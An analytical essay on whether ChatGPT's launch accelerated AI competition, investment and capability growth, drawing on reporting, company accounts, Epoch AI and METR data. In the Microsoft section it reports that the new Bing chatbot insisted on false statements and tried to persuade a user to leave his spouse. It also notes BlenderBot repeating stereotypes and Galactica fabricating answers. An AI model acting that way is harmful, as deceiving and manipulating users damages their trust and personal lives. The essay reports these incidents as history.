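On 20 October 2022, almost six weeks before ChatGPT's launch, two news organisations reported that OpenAI was in "advanced talks" to raise funding from Microsoft, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly in advanced talks to raise funding from Microsoft* (2022). The amount was still unclear. Documents for other investors set a target of closing the deal by the end of 2022, according to Semafor's *Microsoft eyes $10 billion bet on ChatGPT* (2023).

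ChatGPT doesn't seem to have raised the price much either. Semafor's sources said the deal would value OpenAI at $29 billion, including the new money. Without Microsoft's $10 billion, that is $19 billion, slightly less than the nearly $20 billion valuation in a 2021 sale of OpenAI shares. The comparison is rough because the deal was complicated and technology companies had generally lost value since 2021. Still, if ChatGPT had transformed Microsoft's view of OpenAI's value, the price should have risen more.

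Microsoft's investment in OpenAI was already under way, and ChatGPT may at most have made it easier to approve. In January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent the board a memo projecting a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero. He also said Microsoft couldn't afford to build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, so it had to divert scarce computing power from its own AI teams. Musk's lawsuit also named Microsoft, which gave Nadella a reason to stress the risk, but the 2022 email shows that he was worried about depending on OpenAI well before ChatGPT. The October talks also weaken the theory that OpenAI released ChatGPT to attract money, because its largest investor was already negotiating when executives ordered the release.

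Microsoft had also been working on a Bing chatbot since at least 2016, and some users came across test versions in 2021 and 2022, according to Directions on Microsoft (2023). It launched the new Bing on 7 February 2023. In mid-March it confirmed that Bing had been running on GPT-4 for five weeks, Fortune reported, so Microsoft had released OpenAI's best model to the public before OpenAI announced it. Since GPT-4 had been nearly ready the previous autumn, Microsoft could probably have launched something similar in the first half of 2023 without ChatGPT. ChatGPT most likely hastened the launch, perhaps by a few weeks or months, and made the public much more curious about it.

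If that is right, Google would soon have faced a serious threat to its search business even without ChatGPT. Its code red might have come in spring 2023 instead of December 2022. But a new version of Bing might have alarmed Google less if ChatGPT hadn't already shown how many people wanted a chatbot.

Nadella welcomed the competition, telling The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", meaning Google. Fortune reported that he defended the product's early release at the launch, saying of developing AI to fit human preferences and social norms, "you're not going to do that in a lab". Microsoft had reason to be more careful, because users had trained its 2016 chatbot Tay to make racist remarks. The new Bing soon insisted on false statements and tried to persuade a user to leave his spouse. Microsoft limited the chatbot that month, according to Fox Business' *How Google became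 cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, but had opened it to almost everyone by mid-March.

### Meta, Musk and the Chinese companies

Meta had released chatbots before OpenAI did, with embarrassing results. After ChatGPT, some Meta employees circulated memos urging faster approval of AI products. Joelle Pineau, who managed Meta's fundamental AI research, said the company always tried to make its reviews efficient, but that its priority was to make the right decisions. In February 2023, Meta gave researchers LLaMA, a language model, and Mark Zuckerberg set up a new product group for generative AI. The product group looks like a response to ChatGPT, but work on LLaMA more likely began before ChatGPT's launch, because Meta's researchers had already shared a model about the size of GPT-3 in May 2022.

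Elon Musk founded a new competitor, xAI, which he announced in July 2023. By April he was already raising money for it while also calling for a pause in AI development, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google employees say Bard AI was pushed out despite ethical flaws* (2023). In 2026 he told the jury in his lawsuit against OpenAI that he had lost trust in Altman on learning of Microsoft's $10 billion investment, and The Next Web reports that he texted Altman about it in late 2022. That account helps his case. If it is true, his quarrel with OpenAI was about the Microsoft deal, which didn't depend on ChatGPT. But the quarrel doesn't explain why investors would back a newcomer, and ChatGPT's popularity must have made them more willing.

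In China, Baidu had been building its Ernie language models since 2019, and it unveiled a chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023. Its chief executive, Robin Li, admitted that the product wasn't perfect and said Baidu was presenting it because of market demand. Alibaba presented its own chatbot in April. ChatGPT very probably hastened both launches, though the research behind them had begun earlier. Chinese companies had a separate reason to hurry, because the United States had restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022.

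### Faster launches, but faster research?

Google's memo, recording and slides leave little doubt that ChatGPT led Google to reorganise, launch products sooner and accept more risk. The evidence about other companies is thinner and also mostly concerns launches. Those launches don't show whether research sped up, because the best-known products of early 2023 ran on technology the companies already had. Google had built LaMDA long before Bard, and OpenAI had nearly finished GPT-4 before it released ChatGPT.

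Some of the changes may have slowed research for a while. The researchers Google reassigned until May 2023 had less time for longer-term work, and researchers elsewhere could learn less from Google once it published less. The merger of the two laboratories and engineers' easier access to Google's best models could have sped research up. Pichai wrote in the merger announcement that the pace of progress was "faster than ever before", which is weak evidence because a chief executive would probably write that about any reorganisation. If ChatGPT did speed up research, the effect should appear in the models that companies began training after November 2022 and in how much they spent on them.

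## Would another company have released a similar chatbot within months?

How much ChatGPT sped up Google's code red and the hurried launches that followed depends on how soon something else would have caused them. If a rival was about to release an equally good chatbot, ChatGPT brought these changes forward by a few weeks, but it could have brought them forward by years if every rival would otherwise have kept its chatbot in the laboratory. Other companies had at least five systems that looked similar to ChatGPT by the end of November 2022.

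| System | Company | Date | Who could use it | Reception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LaMDA | Google | August 2022 | Small groups who asked for access, in three fixed demos | Best known for an engineer's claim that it was sentient |
| BlenderBot 3 | Meta | August 2022 | Adults in the United States | Offensive remarks, then indifference |
| Sparrow | DeepMind | September 2022 (paper only) | Research participants | No public release |
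| Character.AI | Start-up run by former Google engineers | September 2022 | Anyone | Popular for role-play |
| Galactica | Meta | November 2022, for three days | Anyone | Outcry over false and offensive answers |

### What the earlier systems lacked

In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) described a model of the same name with up to 137 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. For each reply, it produced several candidates, threw out those that looked unsafe, checked facts against outside sources and ranked what was left. Extra training on human ratings brought its conversation closer to human quality, but the model stayed below human level on safety and on backing up its claims.

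Hardly anyone could find out how good Google's LaMDA was. In August 2022 Google began admitting small groups of Americans to an app called AI Test Kitchen, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022). Google (2022) described the app's three demos when it extended the app to New Zealand that October. In the first, users named a place and LaMDA described it. In the second, it broke a goal into smaller tasks, and in the third it held a conversation about "dogs and only dogs". A conversation limited to dogs would not show users that a chatbot could write essays or software.

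DeepMind's Sparrow was closer to ChatGPT in method. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), Glaese, McAleese and colleagues describe training it with RLHF and letting it look up answers with Google Search. The evidence it gave supported its factual answers 78% of the time. When participants tried to make it break one of its rules, they succeeded in 8% of conversations. But Glaese and colleagues present Sparrow as research and warn that the rules needed a lot more work before real-world use.

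DeepMind had built its own RLHF system, Sparrow, about two months before ChatGPT, which weakens Oliver Habryka's argument that no laboratory outside OpenAI and Anthropic had done so. Habryka also said he would be more impressed by teams that didn't descend from OpenAI's early work. Sparrow doesn't meet that standard, because its last-named author, Geoffrey Irving, started OpenAI's larger effort to apply RLHF to language models in 2018 and later moved to DeepMind, as Paul Christiano recounts in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

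Meta's BlenderBot 3 failed for reasons other than size or access. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot with 175 billion parameters, as many as GPT-3, which Meta put on a public web page. Within days it was repeating Jewish stereotypes and seemed unsure whether Joe Biden had won the 2020 election, according to *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022). Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later said it was boring "because it was made safe" and would change the subject if a user asked about religion (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*, 2023). That explanation is flattering to Meta and doesn't account for the stereotypes. Weaker training could explain both the dullness and the offence. According to Glaese and colleagues, neither Meta nor Google had used RLHF on its chatbot.

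*Galactica* (2022) describes a model that was built to organise scientific knowledge and wasn't really a chatbot. It scored 20.4% on a hard mathematics test where a much larger Google model scored 8.8%. Meta advertised that it could summarise papers and write encyclopedia articles, and people were appalled when it made things up. Joelle Pineau of Meta said the gap between what people expected and the state of the research "was too big", according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023). ChatGPT made things up too, but OpenAI said so clearly in its announcement. OpenAI also had a better reputation. A Google employee said people thought it had "fewer sins to pay for" than the big companies, according to an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

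Character.AI is the hardest of the five to dismiss, because anyone could use it more than two months before ChatGPT launched. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had helped build LaMDA. *‘Chat’ with Musk, Trump or Xi* (Tiku, 2022) reported hundreds of thousands of interactions in its first three weeks, a good start but far short of ChatGPT's million users in five days. Users talked to imitations of people such as Albert Einstein and Elon Musk, under a notice that the characters made everything up. The notice protected the company from the kind of backlash that led Meta to withdraw Galactica's demo, but it also discouraged users from relying on the answers, so few people would have seen Character.AI as a competitor to Google's search engine.

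ChatGPT combined several things that its predecessors had only separately: open access, a general purpose, RLHF and a company that could tolerate some embarrassment. John Schulman, who led the work on it, thinks ease of use mattered most. In an interview by Manke of UC Berkeley, he added that ChatGPT may have been slightly above a threshold because it made fewer things up. Christiano blamed the earlier chatbots' failures on much weaker underlying models, while Habryka thought the main difficulty was stopping chatbots from saying controversial things. BlenderBot's first week fits Habryka's explanation, though a better model might also have behaved better.

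### Would Google have launched within a few months?

At a Salesforce conference in October 2025, Sundar Pichai said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". He said the chatbot still had many problems in late 2022 and that people wouldn't have accepted it from Google, according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*.

In April 2026, he told the podcast Cheeky Pint that LaMDA was essentially the same product as ChatGPT and that, somewhere in the multiverse, Google "probably shipped that nine months later". He was speaking loosely and didn't say when the nine months began. He also said the delay was partly technical, because Google had no version that had gone through RLHF end to end, and the version he saw was "a lot more toxic".

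If he was counting from ChatGPT's release, nine months is August 2023, and that estimate is more believable than "a few months". Google needed a company-wide "code red" and a lower bar for safety reviews to open Bard less than four months after ChatGPT. If Google would have launched that soon anyway, the code red barely sped it up. On the nine-month estimate, the code red brought the launch forward by about five months.

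Google's record makes even nine months look optimistic. In 2020 the team behind LaMDA, then called Meena, asked to release it in a limited form, and Google's leaders refused because it didn't meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. The team also tried to add it to Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used each month, but executives didn't allow a public demonstration. Pichai personally asked Shazeer and De Freitas to stay but didn't promise to release the chatbot, and they left in late 2021. These details come from a report carried by Fox Business, based on interviews with people who knew of the discussions.

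Some of the evidence for an early launch comes from Blake Lemoine, the fired Google engineer who said LaMDA was sentient. He said Google considered releasing a version in May 2022 but dropped the idea after his claims caused controversy, and that it planned a full release by the end of that year. Lemoine was a poor judge of what LaMDA was, but he worked on testing it and could have known the plans. He also had little reason to exaggerate how ready Google was. But if he is right, Google had already dropped one possible release, and with a month left in the year it had released only the three demos.

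Google's public statements don't suggest that a launch was close. In early November, a research executive had ruled out unrestricted public access. Five days after ChatGPT's launch, senior vice president James Manyika still said that Google had to be thoughtful about an "extraordinary range of risks", according to Robison's *Google SVP says A.I. breakthroughs are accelerating* (2022). At that month's staff meeting, Jeff Dean said Google was moving "more conservatively than a small startup", according to Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer*, which cited CNBC. Companies don't always reveal their plans, but if a launch had been a few months away, these executives would have had good reason to prepare the public for it.

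In Pichai's favour, Google was getting closer to releasing a similar chatbot. It was expanding AI Test Kitchen, and its vice president of search said it had been demonstrating search products with generated answers internally since early 2022. Google's parent company also knew how to add the missing RLHF, since DeepMind had just used the method on Sparrow. Google and DeepMind still had separate laboratories, but Google could have asked DeepMind for help.

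It is less clear that Google needed RLHF. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly that he considered it commercially unviable. A commenter guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Christiano thought Microsoft had just trained it poorly, noting that Bing repeated itself in ways that LaMDA hadn't in early 2022, even though Google hadn't used RLHF on LaMDA. Pichai's description of a toxic internal version supports Habryka and suggests that Google had months of work left even if its leaders had wanted to launch.

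Pichai has an interest in the answer, because a delay of a few months makes losing the lead look like bad luck, and a high standard for safety makes it look responsible. He compared ChatGPT with YouTube and Instagram, which also surprised big companies. But he also said ChatGPT's launch excited him because he "knew the window had shifted", which weakens his case. If ChatGPT made the public willing to accept a flawed chatbot from Google, then Google would otherwise have kept waiting for a better one. Without ChatGPT, it would more likely have launched a general chatbot in late 2023 or 2024 than in the spring of 2023.

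### The gap between models and what people believed

Christiano's argument, which doesn't depend on Google, is that ChatGPT had such an effect because language models were already much better than people realised. He thought people were bound to find out, "probably at the GPT-4 release" if not before. He accepted that someone could reasonably call ChatGPT's release destructive, but thought some of the investment that followed would have happened anyway. He thinks underlying conditions drive technology more than individual events do, and said Habryka tends to give chance a larger role.

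Christiano wrote this before GPT-4 came out, so he wasn't fitting his argument to a known release date. The timing of GPT-4's training supports him. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the model finished training in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI then tested and improved it before releasing it in March 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*). ChatGPT therefore can't have caused OpenAI to build GPT-4, and at most affected the last few months of work on it.

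The weak point in this argument is that earlier improvements in models hadn't closed the gap. Programmers already had GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but most of the public hadn't noticed. If ChatGPT succeeded largely because it was easy to try, as Christiano himself thought, the gap closes when ordinary people can use a good model. When that happens depends on a company's product plans as well as its research.

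OpenAI planned to release chatbots with GPT-4, but it hadn't always been sure what kind. According to techyes (2024), the team considered a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding, and Schulman argued for keeping it general. A GPT-4 meeting assistant would have done less to change people's minds. Still, when OpenAI announced GPT-4, it reported "human-level performance on various professional and academic benchmarks" (quoted in Willison, 2023), which would have made news even with a dull product. Christiano was probably right that GPT-4 would have closed most of the gap, though perhaps over several months instead of a few days.

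### Could the restraint have lasted?

Habryka's side can point out that Google, DeepMind and Anthropic all had capable chatbots and kept them from the public. LeCun said that Google, Meta and "half a dozen startups" had very similar models, according to Popular Science's *Is ChatGPT groundbreaking?*. He meant to show that OpenAI wasn't special, but the fact that so many companies could have released a chatbot and hadn't is also evidence that they might have gone on waiting. LeCun said they had held back because the systems had "major flaws" and established companies had more to lose than "cash-hungry startups", according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief Yann LeCun calls ChatGPT not particularly innovative*, and both reasons would still have applied in the following months.

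If anything, Meta was becoming more cautious. When it released LLaMA in February 2023, it made researchers fill out a form to get access. VentureBeat reported that LeCun said this was because people "threw vitriol at our face" over Galactica. Meta restricted access even after ChatGPT had shown how forgiving the public could be, so it seems unlikely that it would have taken a bigger risk without ChatGPT.

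The companies also didn't know how popular a chatbot would be. Schulman told Manke that OpenAI had tried its chatbot on 30 or 40 friends and relatives, who liked it but didn't rave about it. A rival with an equally good system would probably have got the same lukewarm response and seen no reason to hurry. Timnit Gebru, who isn't a neutral observer because Google had forced her out, thought Google had been slow because it lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation. She thought ChatGPT supplied that reason by threatening Google's main business, and the code red fits her explanation.

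But because the big companies held back, the people who most wanted to launch left. Shazeer and De Freitas told Tiku that they left Google to get the technology to as many people as possible, and other former Google employees had founded Cohere, Adept, Inflection and Inworld. Start-ups had no search advertising to protect and needed attention. Shazeer also found that user feedback improved the product quickly. Engagement rose by more than 30% the first time he used it. Even if Google and Meta had waited for years, one of these start-ups would probably have built a good general assistant by 2024. They had less computing power and money than OpenAI, so they might have taken longer to make something as good.

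OpenAI wasn't holding back either. It was preparing to release GPT-4, which makes it possible to estimate roughly when a similar chatbot would have appeared without ChatGPT's early launch.

### If OpenAI had waited for GPT-4

In this alternative, the rumour about Anthropic never reaches OpenAI's executives and they keep to their plan. That is only a small change from what happened, and some of the ChatGPT team wanted to wait anyway.

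The public would then have got a good general chatbot up to three and a half months later than it did. The delay might have been slightly shorter if Microsoft had launched its GPT-4 version of Bing first, though without ChatGPT's popularity, that launch seems more likely to have happened in March or April than in February. Many people might then have first encountered the technology through Bing, and its strange behaviour might have alarmed them more than ChatGPT did.

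Without ChatGPT, GPT-4 could also have been a little worse or later. OpenAI said it spent six months aligning the model, partly using lessons from ChatGPT, and it would have learned some of those lessons only after GPT-4's launch. But the engineers and chips that kept ChatGPT running would have been available for GPT-4. Neither effect seems likely to exceed a month or two.

If Google's emergency had come in the spring and Google had taken as long to respond as it did, Bard would have opened in June or July 2023 instead of March. The shock might have been greater, because people would have gone from clumsy assistants to GPT-4 without a few months of the weaker model in between. But the same companies would have been competing, with much the same technology, about three months later.

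### If Google had gone first

If OpenAI had not released ChatGPT in November 2022, it is hard to see how Google could have released a similar chatbot first. On Pichai's nine-month estimate, Google would have been ready in August 2023, five months after GPT-4's release. For Google to launch first, OpenAI would have had to hold back its best model for a year after training it, even though it was short of money and had already planned the launch. Google could have come close to launching before GPT-4 only if the estimate of "a few months" was accurate.

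A more plausible change is that Google would have gone ahead with the release that Lemoine said it considered for May 2022. The public would then have had a general chatbot six months before ChatGPT. It would have been unpolished, and people would have judged it harshly because it came from Google. Google might have withdrawn it within days, as Meta did with Galactica, and become even more cautious. In that case little would have changed, except that OpenAI's staff would have had one more reason to doubt that the public wanted a chatbot.

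If Google's chatbot had succeeded, the company would probably have been less alarmed. It would have had little reason to declare an emergency over its own product, and it could have added the chatbot to search slowly, with warnings and limits. Investors might also have seen the chatbot as another feature from a dominant company instead of a sign that a small company could displace a dominant one, which would have mattered to the start-ups raising money in 2023.

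OpenAI, however, would have been more alarmed. Even a rumour about a much smaller company made it hurry, and by the spring of 2022 it already had a team working on a chatbot. A successful launch by Google would very likely have brought OpenAI's response forward to the summer or autumn. So if Google had gone first, it could have felt less rushed, but the chatbot race would have started up to six months earlier.

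## Did spending and technical progress speed up after November 2022?

If ChatGPT did more than speed up a few product releases, spending on AI and the abilities of AI models should have started to rise faster after November 2022. Both did, but at different times. Funding for start-ups jumped in 2023. The largest technology companies' spending on buildings and equipment rose sharply in 2024. The best models also began to improve faster, probably in 2024, more than a year after the launch.

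### How to find a bend in a trend

Suppose an index of AI ability, measured every six months, has readings of 100, 104, 108, 112, 116, 123, 130 and 137. It rises 4 points per half-year up to the fifth reading and 7 points per half-year after that. The best single straight line through the readings rises 5.2 points per half-year. It is too low at both ends and almost 3 points too high in the middle, and its squared errors add up to 23.6. A line that bends at the fifth reading passes through all eight readings, so it has no error. When researchers don't know where the bend is, they can try thousands of possible dates and keep the one with the smallest sum of squared errors.

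Real readings are noisier than this. A bent line also has more adjustable numbers than a straight one, so it always fits at least as well. It has to fit much better before anyone should believe the bend is real.

Even a convincing bend in the trend doesn't show what caused it. Suppose growth in AI investment rose from 20% a year before ChatGPT to 50% a year afterwards, while growth in a similar industry that ChatGPT didn't affect rose from 10% to 25% because borrowing became cheaper. Then about 15 of the 30 percentage points added to AI investment growth would probably have come without ChatGPT. An analyst with no comparison group would credit all 30 to the launch.

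### Investors reacted first

Start-ups working on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, raised $2.7 billion in 110 deals in 2022, according to The Economist's *The race of the AI labs heats up* (February 2023). Stanford University's annual AI survey, the AI Index, put private investment in generative AI at $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times its own figure for 2022. It reported $33.9 billion for 2024, 18.7% more than its revised total for 2023.

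Total private investment in AI is a rough comparison for the 2023 jump in generative AI investment. The total fell slightly that year, so easier borrowing or general enthusiasm for AI can't explain the jump. But some of the money probably came from investors who would otherwise have backed other kinds of AI, and some start-ups had a reason to start calling their products generative.

The 2023 total may include Microsoft's full $10 billion investment in OpenAI. If so, about $12 billion of the increase came from elsewhere. Microsoft was negotiating its investment before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT's launch explains little of it. The remaining $12 billion is close to Oliver Habryka's guess of $10 billion, although his guess was about a much broader total.

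Investors had just learned how many people wanted to use ChatGPT, and they seem to have been reacting to that demand rather than to a technical lead. In early 2023, with the help of a Google engineer, The Economist gave ChatGPT and Google's unreleased LaMDA chatbot the same questions. LaMDA answered five of ten competition maths problems correctly and ChatGPT three. On ten reading questions from an American school-leavers' exam, ChatGPT got nine right and LaMDA seven. Ten questions per test are too few to rank the chatbots, but the results suggest that OpenAI's and Google's technology was at a similar level.

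### The big companies spent more a year later

Large technology companies pay for most of their AI work themselves, so this spending doesn't appear in the figures for private investment. Their capital spending, which covers buildings and equipment that last for years, is a better guide. The table shows it in billions of dollars, using figures from the companies' accounts.

| Year | Alphabet (Google) | Meta | Microsoft (year to June) | Total |
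| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 25 | 19 | 21 | 64 |
| 2022 | 31 | 32 | 24 | 87 |
| 2023 | 32 | 28 | 28 | 89 |
| 2024 | 53 | 39 | 44 | 136 |
| 2025 | 91 | 72 | 65 | 228 |

(The totals add the unrounded figures.)

Total spending barely rose in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's launch, then grew by more than half in 2024 and by about two-thirds in 2025. A reader looking only at the 2023 figures could have concluded that ChatGPT had no effect on spending.

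Spending lagged because companies need time to find sites, get electricity and order chips, and accounts record most of the cost as the work goes on. Companies could also take money from other projects, so they may have shifted a lot of spending to AI in 2023 even though the total was flat. But a delay of a year or more gave other causes time to contribute. By 2024 the companies had seen GPT-4, their own AI products had paying customers, and each could see the others ordering chips. ChatGPT started much of this, but the accounts don't show how much of the increase in spending it caused.

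### The largest training runs did not grow faster

Spending more on AI doesn't necessarily mean training larger models. Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Common estimates are about 3 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3 (2020) and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025.

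By these estimates, the computing power used in training grew by a factor of about 4.5 a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and about 3.9 a year between GPT-4 and Grok 4. The Grok 4 estimate is uncertain because xAI hasn't said exactly how much it used in the later stages of training. Epoch AI used a range whose high end is about 1.7 times its low end, but even the high end gives growth by a factor of only 4.4 a year. Series going back to 2010 show growth by a factor of four to five a year.

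These three models show no sign that the race made the biggest training runs grow faster than they already were, though three is a very small sample and OpenAI never published the figure for GPT-4. But the extra spending may have prevented a slowdown, which a test for a change in the growth rate can't detect. Each step up in size costs several times more than the last, so a company that could afford GPT-4 in 2022 couldn't necessarily have afforded a run more than twenty times larger in 2025.

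The largest training run also uses only part of a company's computing power. With more chips, a company can run more experiments, train several models at once and serve more users. Growth in those uses can speed up even if growth in the largest run doesn't.

### A year without a new record

To compare models of different ages, Epoch AI combines the results of nearly 40 tests, or benchmarks, into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. No single benchmark covers the whole period, because old models fail almost every question on the newest benchmarks and new models get almost everything right on the oldest. The index links the benchmarks through models that were tested on more than one, so it can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks.

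Epoch AI published scores for 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Seventeen of them set a record by scoring higher than every earlier model. GPT-3.5, dated March 2022, held the record for a year until GPT-4 took it. GPT-4 held it for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. So only one model set a record in the fifteen months after ChatGPT's launch, and OpenAI had finished training it before the launch.

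After that, a new model took the lead every 57 days on average, from Claude 3 Opus to Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

Companies also began to release models more often. In Epoch AI's list, Anthropic's main releases were roughly four months apart from July 2023 to February 2025, and the gaps then shrank to 87, 75 and 55 days. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 fourteen weeks after GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 four weeks after that. By November 2026, Google had launched four versions of Gemini 4 alone. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) also describes Google's launch schedule as faster.

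Shorter gaps between releases are weak evidence of faster progress because a company can split one large improvement across several releases. They are better evidence that companies feel pressure to respond quickly to a rival's new model. But the gaps shrank most in 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's launch, so it is hard to link the change to that launch in particular.

### When the index began to rise faster

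Epoch AI tested whether the seventeen record scores began rising at a different rate, trying 5,000 possible dates for the change. The best fit was 8 April 2024, sixteen months after ChatGPT's launch. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, 1.85 times as fast.

The evidence for a bend is fairly strong. The bent line did better by factors of 13.5 and 5.7 on two standard scores that penalise extra adjustable parameters. When Epoch AI drew 2,000 new random samples from the data, the bent line did better in 90% of them on one score and about 80% on the other. The size and date of the change are much less certain. The 90% interval runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 for the date.

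ChatGPT's launch falls just outside that interval, which begins three days after GPT-4's release. The early part of the interval depends on very few models, because GPT-4 was the only one to set a record between March 2022 and February 2024. Epoch AI also warns that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain, so the slope before ChatGPT is estimated from the least reliable data.

The index also couldn't detect a small effect. If ChatGPT brought the next model forward by three and a half months, that would have raised the record at that time by about 2.4 points, but the uncertainty range for GPT-4's score is 18 points wide. Models could therefore easily have arrived a few months early in 2023 without a visible change in the index. A lasting doubling of the pace from the end of 2022 should have been visible by early 2024, but the record was then only about a point above GPT-4's score.

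As with IQ scores, a rise from 120 to 130 on the index also may not represent the same gain in ability as a rise from 140 to 150, so the apparent change of pace depends partly on how the index converts test results into points. Epoch AI has pointed out that a real acceleration might be gradual, with no single correct date.

### How long a task can an AI complete?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has a measure that is easier to picture. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it defined a model's time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. If the curve crosses 50% at tasks that take people an hour, the model's time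 horizon is one hour, even if the model needs only a few minutes.

The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, so doubling time is a natural measure of its pace. The first three rows of the table come from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), and the last comes from METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

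| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year at that pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Historical trend, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| METR's estimate in November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The 2024 pace was only slightly faster than the historical one, and the large change came afterwards. METR's scores, as reproduced by Epoch AI, show the same pattern. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. OpenAI's o1-preview reached 22 minutes in September 2024, an average of one doubling every 194 days. OpenAI's o3 reached 91 minutes 216 days later, which is one doubling about every 108 days. Epoch AI looked for a change in pace in METR's series and found a 40% speed-up starting in October 2024.

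METR's recent update used new and harder tasks, on which public models now reach up to 27 hours. The new tasks might explain part of the difference between the doubling times of 135 days and 3.6 months (about 110 days). The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, whereas a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. The reanalysis did not test whether METR had timed people with more skill on the harder tasks, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

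Doublings also vary in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 are almost equally hard for AI. It is therefore much easier to raise a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. OpenAI's models passed the 30-minute mark between September and December 2024. Some of their earlier doublings were easy, and the later ones came faster despite being harder. If Fithian is right, ability sped up after 2024 by more than the doubling times suggest.

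Benchmarks also appear to overstate what AI does in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that the length of real tasks AI could complete at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. The levels are hard to compare because real tasks are messier and the companies count them differently. But slower growth in real work would mean that part of the acceleration since 2024 is limited to the kinds of task that benchmarks contain.

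### Why 2024?

The explanation that fits best is reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, in September 2024. Companies train these models with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions to a problem and training strengthens whatever led to the right one. The method works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming.

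Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this explanation. It repeatedly fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data on four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted the following six months. For three measures (the Epoch index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score), two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

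This may also explain why the bend in the Epoch index seems to come in April 2024, five months before o1-preview. The earlier test used two lines that had to meet, so it couldn't show a jump. If ability jumped in September, the steeper line would have had to start sooner to reach the later scores.

The fourth measure, a set of programming problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and companies haven't concentrated on training for such conditions. The data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change. But the result fits the idea that progress sped up mainly where companies could apply the new training. It also makes the agreement between the other three measures less impressive, since all three rely heavily on mathematics and programming.

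*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* can't show whether ChatGPT changed the pace of AI progress, because most of its data starts in 2023. It compares the periods before and after reasoning models appeared, and nearly all of both came after ChatGPT's launch.

New data centres are a less convincing explanation for the change in 2024. Capital spending only rose sharply that year, so companies had little time to build the centres, train models in them and release the results. The largest training runs weren't growing unusually fast either. The spending better explains progress in 2025 and 2026, when companies were applying reinforcement learning to more and larger models. It may also have helped companies release reasoning models when they did, since these models need a lot of computing power to train and use. RLHF is the least convincing explanation for the 2024 change, because OpenAI had already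 released a model trained with it in January 2022.

### AI that helps to build AI

AI could also speed up progress by doing some of the research. This can't explain much of the change in 2024, when the best models could complete only tasks that take a person less than an hour. It is a serious explanation for what has happened since late 2025, but two leading companies have reported different results.

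METR examined Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, with unusual access to the company's internal evidence. It estimated that Anthropic had progressed about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, progress sped up 1.9-fold, but METR had no decisive evidence of the cause (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026).

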